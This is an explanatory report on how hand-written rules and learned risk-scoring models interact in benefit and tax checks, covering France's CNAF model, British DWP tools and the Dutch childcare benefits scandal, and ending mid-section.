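# Do explicit rules constrain learned models in benefit, tax and welfare decisions?

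## Rules, learned models and how an agency combines them

Benefit offices, tax authorities and child protection services receive far more claims, returns and reports than their staff can examine. They process most of them based on what people declare and select some for closer review. Many agencies now make part of this selection with a learned model, which is a program whose decision pattern comes from past cases rather than hand-written instructions. The model scores each case, and officials look more closely at those with high scores.

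Agencies also add a rule layer, meaning conditions that people write and place before, around or after the model. A rule may keep nationality out of the data, cap the number of checks in a month, require an official to look at payroll records before writing to the claimant, or fix how much of a benefit a family must repay after a mistake. Agencies point to these rules when asked what happens if the model is wrong. The rules sometimes do limit the harm, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a learned model picked claims for checking and strict rules then turned faults in the paperwork into ruinous debts. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through fixed rules, without a learned model.

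The local offices of France's national family-benefit fund (CNAF) pay 13.8 million households a month and carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, according to its technical note *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). About 92% of those checks were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with other bodies, chiefly the unemployment service. A learned model accounted for 166,000 checks, under 1% of the total, but for 46% of the on-site checks, in which sworn inspectors have special powers to investigate further, so it matters more to the people concerned than its small share of all checks suggests.

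### Hand-coded and learned systems

People use the words "algorithm" and "AI" for both a written income test and a neural network, which makes it easy to blame the wrong part of a system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five types of system. It separates types only where a technical difference changes what an official, an auditor or a citizen can do with the system.

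| Type | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules in code | Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for benefits |
| Glass-box | The rules come from data, and experts can still read them | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | The rules come from data and resist inspection even by experts | Amazon's abandoned program for screening job applicants |
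| General-purpose | Broad training comes first, often at an outside company, and the agency adapts the result | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | The system pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings | Estonia's Bürokratt, in its planned form |

Risk scoring in benefits, tax and welfare falls mostly in the glass-box and black-box rows, and the rules around it are hand-coded. Rystrøm and colleagues note that many real systems combine types in this way, for instance by placing a black-box model inside a hand-coded decision process. Glass-box and black-box models differ by degree, because a regression with thousands of variables is too complex for anyone to understand even when every coefficient is written down. Hand-coded systems also become too complex to understand when thousands of rules intersect. The American eligibility platforms in the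 table that failed did so mainly because programmers had coded the rules wrongly or distorted the policy when translating it into software.

A risk score can come from a learned model or from a hand-written profile, in which officials choose the factors and weights themselves, and the two look alike from outside. For example, Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the British Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative as a tool that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score, which could be true of either type. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the initiative, said in July 2025 that its only machine-learning model in live service at scale was a different one, for advance payments, so the housing benefit score is presumably something simpler.

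Academic writing is no more careful. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 frequently cited papers on AI in government, and in 50 of them (55%) they could not tell what type of system the paper had studied. In 41%, they found at least one conclusion broader than the system studied could support. Regulation can also go wrong when it separates learned models from other systems. In a 2025 article on automated decision systems in New South Wales, Bello y Villarino et al. found that three-fifths of the systems that count as high-risk under the state's own framework fall outside the European Union's definition of AI, so a law that covers only learned models would miss most of them.

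### How a model learns from past checks

In an invented example, a couple in France receives the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers. One partner earns a modest wage, the other has no job, and their twenty-year-old is a student. They declare their income every three months. Since March 2025, the form has been pre-filled with payroll figures, which the couple can correct.

Each month CNAF's model gives a household's file a risk score, which estimates how likely the file is to contain overpayments that total at least €600 and have run for at least six months. CNAF had to choose this target before it could train the model. It left out underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the money that checks put right. Its reason is that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a fair reason, but it means that a household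 does not get a high score for being owed money by the state.

The examples came from a random sample of 12,000 files. Inspectors had checked each file in full and found an overpayment of the chosen kind in 18% of them. This is the base rate, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that contain what the agency wants to find. CNAF then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a file a weight so that the combined weights separate the files with large overpayments from the rest as well as possible.

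CNAF publishes the weights as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and in a logistic regression the effects of different features on the odds multiply. In the version of the model for periods before the prefilled forms, a partner without a job multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.3, a child over 19 by 1.5, a student child by 1.5, benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month by 1.5, and a *prime d'activité* above €250 a month by 2.7. For the invented couple, these five features alone multiply the odds by about 12. If their probability would otherwise have been 3% (also an invented figure), the model puts it at about 27%. That figure describes households with those features, and nobody has looked at the couple's payslips at this point.

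Agencies often have no random sample on which to train a model. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a model of unlawful welfare receipt whose labels came from municipal demands for repayment. People who had received such a demand were labelled unlawful recipients, and everyone else was labelled lawful, including people who had never been checked. A model trained on these labels learns in part where inspectors used to look. The income data posed another problem. When a municipality finds that someone has received welfare unlawfully, it stops the payments and the person's income falls, so low income can look like a predictor of unlawful receipt when it is a result of detection. To reduce this leak, the researchers used personal data from before January 2015 and findings only from after it.

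If an agency keeps retraining a model on cases the model itself selected, the first of these problems can get worse with each round. CNAF has a rule against this, which keeps the model unchanged for several years after it is built. The drawback is that the model becomes outdated. The previous version was built on data from October 2015 to March 2017, and local offices used it from late 2019 until January 2026, through a reform of the *prime d'activité* in 2019 and of housing aid in 2021.

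### Input rules and proxies

An input rule governs which data a model may use. CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain a link between that variable and overpayments. It dropped sex and address under this test but kept certain ages of household members, such as children's ages, because entitlements change at fixed birthdays. It excluded nationality from the start, even though the law sets special conditions for foreign nationals that can lead to overpayments, and so gave up information that might have improved the predictions. It also excluded past checks, past disputes, and traces of behaviour such as log-ins and telephone calls.

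Even when a rule bars a model from using a variable, the permitted variables may include proxies, which carry information about the forbidden one. A string of short work permits, for example, would reveal a good deal about nationality. In Britain, DWP uses a model to check Universal Credit advances, which are payments ahead of a claimant's first regular benefit. IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported assurances from DWP that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals for checking than UK nationals. Proxies are one possible explanation. DWP offers another, that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so a false claim may resemble honest claims from a particular group.

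The French model uses income openly rather than through a proxy. CNAF concedes that low earners face more checks than the well-off, and calls this unavoidable when most benefits depend on income. It adds that households with no income face fewer checks than those with small, changing wages, and would face more if the agency chose files at random. However, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from the lawyers' union SAF, calls the scoring a deliberate targeting of the most disadvantaged. The union is among the organisations that took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, when the older version of the model was still in use.

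### From score to check

A selection rule turns scores into a list of cases. It may be a cut-off, as in the Advances model, where every request above a certain score goes to an official. It may also be a ranking, as in France, or a monthly quota. Some selection rules ignore the score. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) funds English, Scottish and Welsh councils to carry out full reviews of standard pension-age cases only. CNAF imposes a minimum gap between model-driven checks of the same household. The gap was 12 or 18 months until March 2026 and has been 24 months since, so the invented couple could have the highest score in their département every month and still not face another model-driven check for two years.

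The quality of a selection depends on its precision, the share of flagged cases that contain what the system is meant to find. If an agency picks cases at random, precision equals the base rate, which would be 18% in France. A model is worth having only if its precision is higher than that. CNAF plans to compare its model with both a random draw and a one-line rule that picks the households with the largest payments.

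A model's precision in a pilot can be a poor guide to its precision in use. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, compares the two for housing benefit. In the pilot, two out of three high-risk cases involved a wrong payment. After three years of real use, the figure was one in three, and the group estimates that reviews that found nothing cost about £4.4 million. The pilot sample may have been unusual, or the base rate may have fallen as earlier reviews corrected errors. One in three might still be well above the rate that random selection would find, but nobody can tell without the base rate.

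After a case is flagged, an agency can apply a cross-check, a rule that tests the case against separate information before anyone contacts the claimant. For the invented couple, this would mean looking up payroll data before an inspector writes to them. CNAF uses payroll data earlier, on the prefilled form, and a household's corrections to that form can raise its score. In the newer version of the model, the score rises by a factor of 2.9 if a household lowers the prefilled income by more than €150 a month on average, on at least two forms, and the specialist unit has not verified the corrections. Until they are verified, a household that rightly corrects a payroll mistake gets the same increase as one that hides wages.

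Human review means that an official must examine the case before the decision takes effect. How much it adds depends on what the official sees. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, the employee who handles a referral gets no risk rating and isn't told that a model produced the referral. The employee therefore has to decide on the evidence in the claim. A random control group is mixed in with the high-risk requests, which shows what officials find in requests chosen without the model. French inspectors, by contrast, work from the ranked list.

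An override rule sets out who may depart from a score, in which direction and with what justification. CNAF's rule is loose. Inspectors can skip a high-scoring file because of other information or simply because the address does not fit the day's route. The agency intends to track how many files at each score level remain unchecked after several months. How closely inspectors follow the score also matters legally. Minutes from CNAF's ethics committee record a warning that the process may count as an automated decision in law, even with a person involved, if the score determines what that person does.

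### From error to consequence

A consequence rule sets what happens after an error is found or a claimant fails to respond. For most French households, a check covers the past two years, or longer in cases of fraud, so whether an official classifies a mistake as fraud affects the size of the debt. Inspectors classify 7% of the model-driven checks as fraud, after a formal procedure. The British rule for advances limits the harm from a refusal, because the claimant can ask again and the Universal Credit claim does not automatically end.

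Housing benefit is stricter. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a page for residents of a district in southern England, tells pensioners that being selected for review does not mean the council suspects them of anything. It also says the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within one month. Failing to return the form is enough for a suspension, even if the council has found nothing wrong with the claim.

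### What speaks for rules

Agencies adopt rules partly for their real advantages, the most obvious of which is equal treatment. CNAF lists treating households in the same situation alike among its duties. A frozen model is also consistent, in the narrow sense that identical files get identical scores, but it does not guarantee that differences between scores rest on defensible grounds. With a written rule, somebody had to choose the grounds and can be asked to explain them. Random selection is the purest form of equal treatment. According to the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean selecting at random or at least justifying any other method very rigorously.

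The second advantage of explicit rules is legality. A legislature sets the conditions for entitlement to a benefit, and a program that applies those conditions is at least designed for the right task. A learned model estimates what tends to happen in similar cases. An agency can use that estimate to decide which cases to examine, but no statute makes a person's entitlement depend on how other people with the same household composition filled in their forms. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly argue that predictive accuracy is not the goal in itself for learned systems in government, because public decisions also have to reflect legal and moral commitments.

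Written rules are also traceable. When one produces a wrong refusal, an official or a judge can find the clause responsible, and changing it corrects every case at once. Learned models can offer some of this traceability. CNAF chose logistic regression partly so that people could follow it, and it published the source code on 15 January 2026. SAF welcomed the release but replied that transparency alone is not enough, which is correct in that a weight people can read may still be unjust.

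The weaknesses of rules come from the same properties. A wrong rule is applied consistently to everyone it covers. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule mentions neither sex nor parenthood, but it may exclude women on maternity leave. They also warn that hand-coded systems overlook differences in local circumstances and make it unclear who is accountable, because the officials who meet claimants are not the programmers who wrote the code.

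### Four tests and a worked example

A rule meant to constrain a model can look protective but fail to change outcomes when the model is wrong, which creates false confidence. Four tests help to tell such rules from useful ones.

1. Can the rule change the outcome when the model is wrong?
2. Does it use information that the model lacks?
3. Is the rule itself right, both in law and in the data it relies on?
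4. What happens to the person meanwhile?

CNAF's minimum gap between checks does well on the first two. It spares a household from frequent checks when the model keeps scoring it too high, and it uses the date of the last check, which the input rule bars from the model's inputs. It does not protect a household that the model wrongly selects for the first time.

Two rules that both look sensible can be far apart, as an invented example shows. An agency has 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) contain serious errors. Its model flags 1,000 claims, and 300 of those contain serious errors. Its precision is therefore 30%, six times that of random selection. The model misses the other 200 claims with serious errors and wrongly flags 700 of the 9,500 claims without them, or about 7.4%.

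These quantities hang together in one formula. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of wrong claims that the model flags and *f* for the share of honest claims that it flags. Then

precision = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Precision here is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07), or 30%. If an agency applies the same model to a group in which only 1% of claims contain serious errors, and *h* stays at 60% and *f* at 7.4%, precision drops to under 8% because there are far fewer errors to find and slightly more false alarms. A precision figure from one population is therefore weak evidence of the model's precision in another.

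Suppose the agency in the original example of 10,000 claims worries about false flags and sets a quota of at most 500 checks, drawn evenly from the 1,000 flags. Officials now check 150 wrong claims and 350 honest ones. Precision is still 30%, because the quota does not separate wrong claims from honest ones. It spares 350 honest people a check, but it also halves the number of errors found. Checking the 500 highest-scoring claims instead could raise precision if the ranking is sound, but this relies on the model's own information, so a claim with a mistakenly high score would stay near the top.

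Suppose a payroll cross-check instead clears 500 of the 700 false flags, because the payroll records confirm what those people declared. It also wrongly clears 30 of the 300 true ones, perhaps because the error concerns a partner's savings and not wages. That leaves 470 flagged claims, 270 of which contain errors, for a precision of about 57%. The agency misses 30 errors but spares 500 honest people a check. The rule will introduce new mistakes if the payroll data is wrong or if the law counts income differently from the cross-check.

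Finally, the agency has a consequence rule that stops payment when a document is missing. Assume that 20% of honest people fail to send one, because a letter got lost or a landlord would not sign.

| Arrangement | Claims checked | Truly wrong | Precision | Honest claimants who lose payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 140 |
| Model and quota of 500 | 500 | 150 | 30% | 70 |
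| Model and payroll cross-check | 470 | 270 | 57% | 40 |

With the model alone, 140 honest claimants lose their benefit. Putting the cross-check in front of the same rule reduces that number to 40. The model flagged these 40 people wrongly, the payroll data could not clear them, and they then failed to produce a document. The agency could also leave the model and the flags as they are and keep paying until an official has examined each file. Nobody would then lose money for a missing document alone, but the agency would overpay the claims that really are wrong for some weeks longer.

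## Dutch childcare benefits: how the risk model picked claims for checking

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that repays part of what they spend on registered daycare. The office in charge, Toeslagen, belonged to the tax administration and also paid housing benefit. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a learned model, the risk classification model, to choose which new claims and changes to existing claims to check for both benefits. Officials, not the model, decided who was entitled to what, and until late 2019 they applied the law so strictly that a family could lose the whole benefit over a small fault. The model's selection of claims had its own safeguards, but most were weaker than they appeared.

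### From claim to risk score

Dutch benefits are advances. Parents estimate their income and childcare hours for the year, and Toeslagen pays monthly on that basis. After the year ends, it sets the final amount using tax data and statements from childcare providers, and families that received too much have to repay the difference. Until 2012 Toeslagen concentrated on paying quickly and did most of its checking at the end, according to PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study commissioned by the finance ministry. Toeslagen then planned to check before paying, so that fewer families would run up debts. It sped up the introduction of the model after Parliament demanded action over the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

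According to a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021), the payment system first applied the statutory conditions as hand-coded rules and drew up a draft award from the facts on file, such as income, household members and hours of care. Once a month, before any money went out, the model took in all the drafts together with extra data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address, and gave each draft a risk score from 0 to 1. Toeslagen built no such model for its other benefits because the payment system could check the facts behind those well enough. It apparently could not do so for rents and daycare hours, so the agency used the learned model in place of a cross-check.

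Most scores were close to zero. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. With that average, at most one claim in sixteen could have scored 0.8 or higher, even if all the others had scored zero.

The score worked like a points system. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the candidate indicators from experience, according to a second letter published that December by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The model then calculated which indicators and thresholds best separated correct claims from incorrect ones. For instance, if errors were more common among families who lived more than 10 kilometres from their daycare, it would set a threshold at 10 kilometres. Indicators that separated the two groups more sharply counted for more, and some values lowered the score. A small parental contribution to the daycare bill often weighed heavily. Other indicators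 for childcare benefit included the type of care, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner.

Each round of training produced a scorecard that listed the points for every value of every indicator. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained eight of these scorecards for its July 2020 investigation, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The May 2018 scorecard assigned 8 points to one value of the citizenship indicator and to missing and unknown entries, and −1 to the other value.

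Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. It was one for parents and for the officials who reviewed claims, because they saw none of its workings. The analysts who held the scorecards could read the model, so by the typology of Rystrøm and colleagues it was closer to a glass-box system that the agency kept hidden. Amnesty also describes an algorithm that changed itself "independently and autonomously", which is somewhat overstated. Staff supplied the new examples, and the scorecards, which date from March 2016 to April 2019, were three to nine months apart. Toeslagen had not documented the training before March 2016, so the authority could not establish for itself what the model had used in its first three years.

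### Staff capacity as the cut-off

Which claims Toeslagen selected for checking depended on how many officials were available. When few were available, it passed on only the claims with the very highest scores, which the Staatssecretaris van Financiën justified as a way to keep delays short. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received two other accounts. An employee told it that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to officials, while Toeslagen had told the National Ombudsman that officials in principle checked every claim scoring above 0.8, plus the next highest-scoring ones.

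PwC's totals fit a variable cut-off better than a fixed hundred claims a month. Officials received 26,054 high-scoring childcare claims from 2014 to 2019, or about 370 for each month in which the model ran. The yearly number of selections for the two benefits combined rose until 2017, then fell because Toeslagen had cut the staff time for this work. A claim that an official held back in 2017 might therefore have gone through unchecked in 2019 with the same score.

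The cut-off limited how many people the model's mistakes could affect, but a claim that the model wrongly ranked at the very top was first in line for review however many staff were available. A further automatic filter then removed claims whose review would have interfered with other work, such as the handling of an objection or a complaint. This kept two teams from doing conflicting work on the same file, but it did not test whether the claim contained an error.

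PwC found that some checks came from hand-written rules in the same software, which used the model's prepared data but not its scores. The "high benefit, high risk" rule sent a claim to an official whenever the benefit exceeded a set amount. The "hard stoppers" caught claims that were probably invalid on their face, such as daycare for a child over 14 or housing benefit without a valid address. These rules at least pointed to a specific doubt, which a high risk score did not.

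### What the reviewing officials knew

Human review was the main safeguard. An official checked each selected claim against the legal conditions and could release it, correct it or ask for documents. The State Secretary for Finance stressed that these officials knew neither the risk score nor why the claim had been selected. In principle this protects the claimant, because an official who has not seen a high score cannot defer to it.

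PwC interviewed 56 employees and learned that officials did know the claims they were reviewing had scored high. Several interviewees said that reviewers asked for evidence as their instructions required and may have searched it with extra care to confirm the high score. Dutch officials had no reason to think that the next file might be an ordinary one, unlike DWP staff, whose Advances referrals include a random control group.

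Because officials were not told what had raised a claim's score, they could not go straight to the doubtful point or tell the parent what it was. In September 2021 Toeslagen decided to test a replacement on 500 housing benefit claims, using a hand-written profile with signals such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Under that design, the official knows why the claim was selected and tells the claimant.

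PwC counted what happened to the claims that the old model selected between 2014 and 2019.

| | Housing benefit | Childcare benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to officials for a high score | 66,828 | 26,054 | 92,882 |
| Claims investigated | 55,572 | 20,650 | 76,222 |
| Benefit corrected downwards | 45,255 | 16,336 | 61,591 |
| Benefit corrected upwards | 4,115 | 1,814 | 5,929 |
| Entries in the fraud register | 515 | 1,208 | 1,723 |
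| Labels of intent or gross negligence | 599 | 2,751 | 3,350 |

Officials let about 18% of the selected claims through with no recorded investigation, so they did not simply follow the model. Two-thirds of the selected claims ended in a lower benefit, and in 6% of cases the claimant ended up with more money. PwC concludes from these reductions that Toeslagen saved more than 60,000 people from having to repay money later.

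That conclusion assumes that every downward correction fixed a real error. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën had already conceded that Toeslagen wrongly reduced some benefits when parents did not send documents or when it failed to record them properly. Two-thirds is therefore the share of selected claims that officials cut, and the model's precision was lower by some unknown amount. PwC could also count only investigations that left a letter or a correction, so officials may have looked into more claims than the table shows and found nothing wrong.

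The last two rows differ sharply between the benefits. Officials labelled nearly 11% of the selected childcare claims, and under 1% of the selected housing claims, as involving intent or gross negligence. This label could disqualify a person from a tailored repayment plan. PwC could not tell whether the model's selection had led to the label, because other checks could also lead to it.

### Payment during the review

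According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen suspended benefit payments as soon as a claim was selected. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën gave a narrower account. A new claimant got nothing until the review ended, which took one to several months and could cause financial trouble. Someone who already received the benefit kept the old amount, and Toeslagen held back only the increase they had asked for.

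The two accounts differ only for existing claimants, and there the narrower one has somewhat better support. Amnesty cites the data protection authority's finding that a high score could delay payment of the advance. The authority relied on a written statement by the tax administration, which refers to a delay in paying "the (new) benefit amount". The ministry was inconsistent, however, as a second letter, from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), summarised the effect as postponed payment of the benefits concerned, without this distinction. Even on the narrower account, a parent who had taken on more daycare hours had to cover the extra cost until an official reviewed the file. Both accounts describe only the period before the official made a decision, which could be to stop the benefit altogether.

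### Training on earlier checks

The model's first training examples were mostly claims that officials had reviewed by hand and judged correct or incorrect. Over the years Toeslagen added claims that officials had reviewed because the model selected them, and some claims drawn at random.

The model's own selections skewed its training examples towards the kinds of claim it already scored high. CNAF avoids this problem by freezing its model. The random samples countered the skew by adding claims from the whole range, though how much they helped depended on their share of the examples. They could also have shown how often claims in general needed correcting, as a base rate for judging the two-thirds correction rate. Retraining seems to have corrected at least one pattern the model had learned early on. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported that non-Dutch citizenship counted for less each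 year as the model received more examples of correct claims from non-Dutch applicants.

No sampling method can correct a wrong verdict, however. In an invented example, 5% of claims are truly wrong in each of two groups, and officials mark a claim as incorrect whenever a document is missing. In the first group, 10% of honest parents fail to produce every document. In the second, where more people struggle with Dutch forms, 30% do. Even a random sample would then show 14.5% incorrect claims in the first group and 33.5% in the second. A model trained on that sample would rate the second group as more than twice as risky, although its members make no more real errors. Strict rules for judging claims could therefore affect the scores used to pick later claims for checking. Toeslagen seems to have recognised that its old examples of correct and incorrect claims were unsuitable, and it decided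 not to reuse them when it designed the replacement.

One project might have allowed a proper comparison of error rates in high- and low-scoring claims. In 2015 Toeslagen began sampling low-scoring claims for a "Green Lane", which would let such claims through without review. The Green Lane had to meet a legal tolerance of 95% certainty that no more than 1 to 1.5% of claims contained errors. PwC reports that the samples proved too much work and that Toeslagen gave up in 2016. The low-scoring claims were also checked less strictly, because officials judged them without asking the claimants or anyone else for information, whereas people with high scores often had to provide documents to prove their claims. Any difference in error rates would partly have reflected this difference in checks.

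### Citizenship and the age of a citizen number

For most of the model's lifetime, no rule excluded nationality as an input. One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the risk score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën said the indicator was used because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes had difficulty with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013 and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

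Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. The first removal was a by-product of retraining, not a safeguard, because the indicator no longer improved the predictions. Toeslagen attributed this to better public information and an improved application form. In the housing model, the indicator still had slight predictive value, so removing it meant giving up some information. The data protection authority was already investigating by then.

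An indicator can also become redundant because other indicators carry the same information. One indicator in the model that may have had this effect on others was "Leeftijd bsn", the age of a person's citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands normally get this number as babies, and immigrants get it when they register. A 35-year-old whose number is three years old has almost certainly arrived recently. Toeslagen's staff had written in the model's data protection impact assessment that the indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The government released this 75-page document in November 2021 with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). The ministry did not tell parliament and the data protection authority that the indicator could be linked to nationality until April 2022.

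The proxy also weakens the ministry's assurance that the model scored a person with Dutch and another nationality exactly like a person with only Dutch nationality. That was true of the citizenship indicator. But a naturalised Dutch citizen who came to the Netherlands as an adult has a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there, and the model could use that difference. Banning only the nationality field would not have removed it.

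### Whom the model selected

In 2022 the ministry compared people selected by the model and then reviewed by officials with all recipients of the benefits at the time. The comparison, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, covered about 79,000 people from 2014 to 2019. This is fewer than the number of selected claims because the model picked some people more than once. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a larger share of the selected group than of all recipients. An earlier look at the 1,000 highest childcare scores had similarly shown many single parents in cities who had family incomes under €20,000, several children in daycare and long distances to travel.

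In 2021 the ministry offered the partial explanation that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits. But the model estimated the risk that a claim was wrong, not the amount of money at stake, so this explanation holds only if claims for larger benefits are also wrong more often. The ministry did not rule out bias, and it admitted that Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but had given too little thought to its purpose and overall results.

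The Staatssecretaris van Financiën also said in 2022 that lack of Dutch citizenship could never lead to selection on its own. This is true, but the citizenship indicator could still decide whether a parent was checked. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and two parents submit identical claims that would each score 0.78 without the indicator. If the indicator raises one parent's score to 0.83, only that parent faces a check and a delay. No indicator could lead to selection on its own, so the same defence would cover any indicator Toeslagen chose to include.

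The analysis supports a more careful version of the argument, that citizenship may have been decisive for only a minority of those selected. The selected people differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, and most would probably have stayed in the top group if one of their characteristics had been different. The ministry did not rely on this argument, and concluded that Toeslagen should not have used the model in this form.

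### The data protection authority's findings

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found in 2020 that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file without needing them, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The fraud searches were database searches and involved no learned model. After one fraud signal, for example, Toeslagen retrieved the details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013. The authority also judged the second and third practices discriminatory.

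Nationality matters for childcare benefit because a foreign national must be living in the country lawfully to receive it, but the yes-or-no indicator could not show whether an applicant met this legal condition. The authority proposed an indicator that would have come closer to testing it, by recording whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU national registered with a Dutch municipality, or another national with a valid residence permit. Toeslagen's indicator treated foreign nationality itself as a sign of error, even when the person's right to the benefit was beyond doubt.

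In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations together (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister had accepted the findings in September 2020 and said that the higher chance of a check for non-Dutch applicants should never have arisen. Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch means scoring them on nationality. That is hard to dispute, and the authority saw it the same way.

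In July 2017 the tax administration wrongly told the authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare claims for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected this in April 2019, when nationality had already been removed from the childcare model. Toeslagen did not adopt the impact assessment that should have identified such risks until March 2021. By then it no longer used the model. It had stopped using it in November 2019 because it needed the staff for objections and complaints, and had shut it down for good in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection law.

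### Risk scores in other investigations

The limited safeguards around the score applied only to the monthly check before payment, but the scores were also used outside it. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that Toeslagen had not used the model in its investigations of suspected organised abuse, known as CAF cases. The State Secretary for Finance withdrew that statement four months later and ordered the inquiry that PwC carried out.

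PwC found that a screening team had added risk scores to 41 of 79 "quick scans", short files on possible organised fraud that often centred on a daycare provider. The team looked up the scores of more than 9,000 people in this way. In three of the scans, the scores contributed to the decision to open a case. In two other cases, staff gave the scores as a reason for drawing up the investigation order. One of those two cases led to an investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. The model had learned to estimate whether a single claim contained a mistake, but Toeslagen was using its output as a sign of deliberate, organised fraud.

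Toeslagen also took part in 73 neighbourhood projects with municipalities and other agencies, and used the risk scores to choose addresses in ten of them. In those ten projects it put forward 561 addresses, including 107 chosen partly or wholly because of a score. For 56 of the 107, the score was the only reason. The agencies discussed an address only if at least one other agency had flagged it independently, and then decided together which ones to investigate. This was a real cross-check, because the other agencies had their own information and never saw the score. Of the 107 addresses, 11 led to a change in someone's benefit, compared with 31 of the 454 that Toeslagen had picked on other grounds. The score may have been a slightly better guide, but the numbers are small and PwC warns that some of the changes may have had other causes.

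Some of the reuse was meant to help people. Toeslagen mapped the scores to find areas where a temporary help desk would do the most good. It also used the model's prepared data, but not the scores, in a separate model that predicted who would have trouble with repayments, and it offered those people personal guidance.

PwC found no systematic use of the scores elsewhere in the tax administration. Staff refused requests from outside Toeslagen but generally granted those from colleagues, and they kept no record of what they handed over. PwC did not search individual mailboxes, so the full extent of the sharing is unknown.

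## Dutch childcare benefits: what strict rules did after a claim was picked

Officials decided selected childcare files without a learned model, by applying rules that set the consequences for families. The harshest rule, known as "all or nothing", took away a family's benefit for the whole year if any part of the payments or paperwork fell short. Another rule treated many of the people this left in debt as if they had acted deliberately, and denied them affordable repayment terms. Some families faced these rules because the model had selected them, but many others came under them in other ways.

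### All or nothing

Parents had to prove that they had daycare costs and how much these were. They needed a contract stating the hourly rate, the hours per year and the duration. They also had to pay the provider's full bill during the year or shortly afterwards, including the personal contribution, which was the part the benefit did not cover. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution was enough for Toeslagen to reclaim the whole year's benefit, although the parents had already spent it on daycare.

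In one court case, a parent had daycare costs of €11,891 for 2013 and could prove payment of all but €115.44, less than 1% of the total. Toeslagen set the benefit for that year at zero.

In an invented example with similar figures, a family's daycare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 80% of that, or €9,600, and they pay the other €2,400 themselves. They can prove payments of €11,880.

| | Benefit in proportion to proven costs | All or nothing |
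|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €11,880 | €0 |
| Benefit due | €9,504 | €0 |
| Family must repay | €96 | €9,600 |

The same €120 gap produces a debt a hundred times larger under the strict rule. The debt depends on the size of the benefit and hardly on the size of the mistake. A better-off family with the same bill and gap, but a benefit of 40%, would owe €4,800. Parents on low incomes generally faced the largest debts because their benefit was the highest.

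Someone who owed money to Toeslagen could normally ask for a personal repayment plan, with monthly payments based on what they could afford. If the invented family can spare €60 a month, they pay €1,440 over two years. The tax administration then stops asking for payments, though for another three years it can deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds.

### The label of intent or gross negligence

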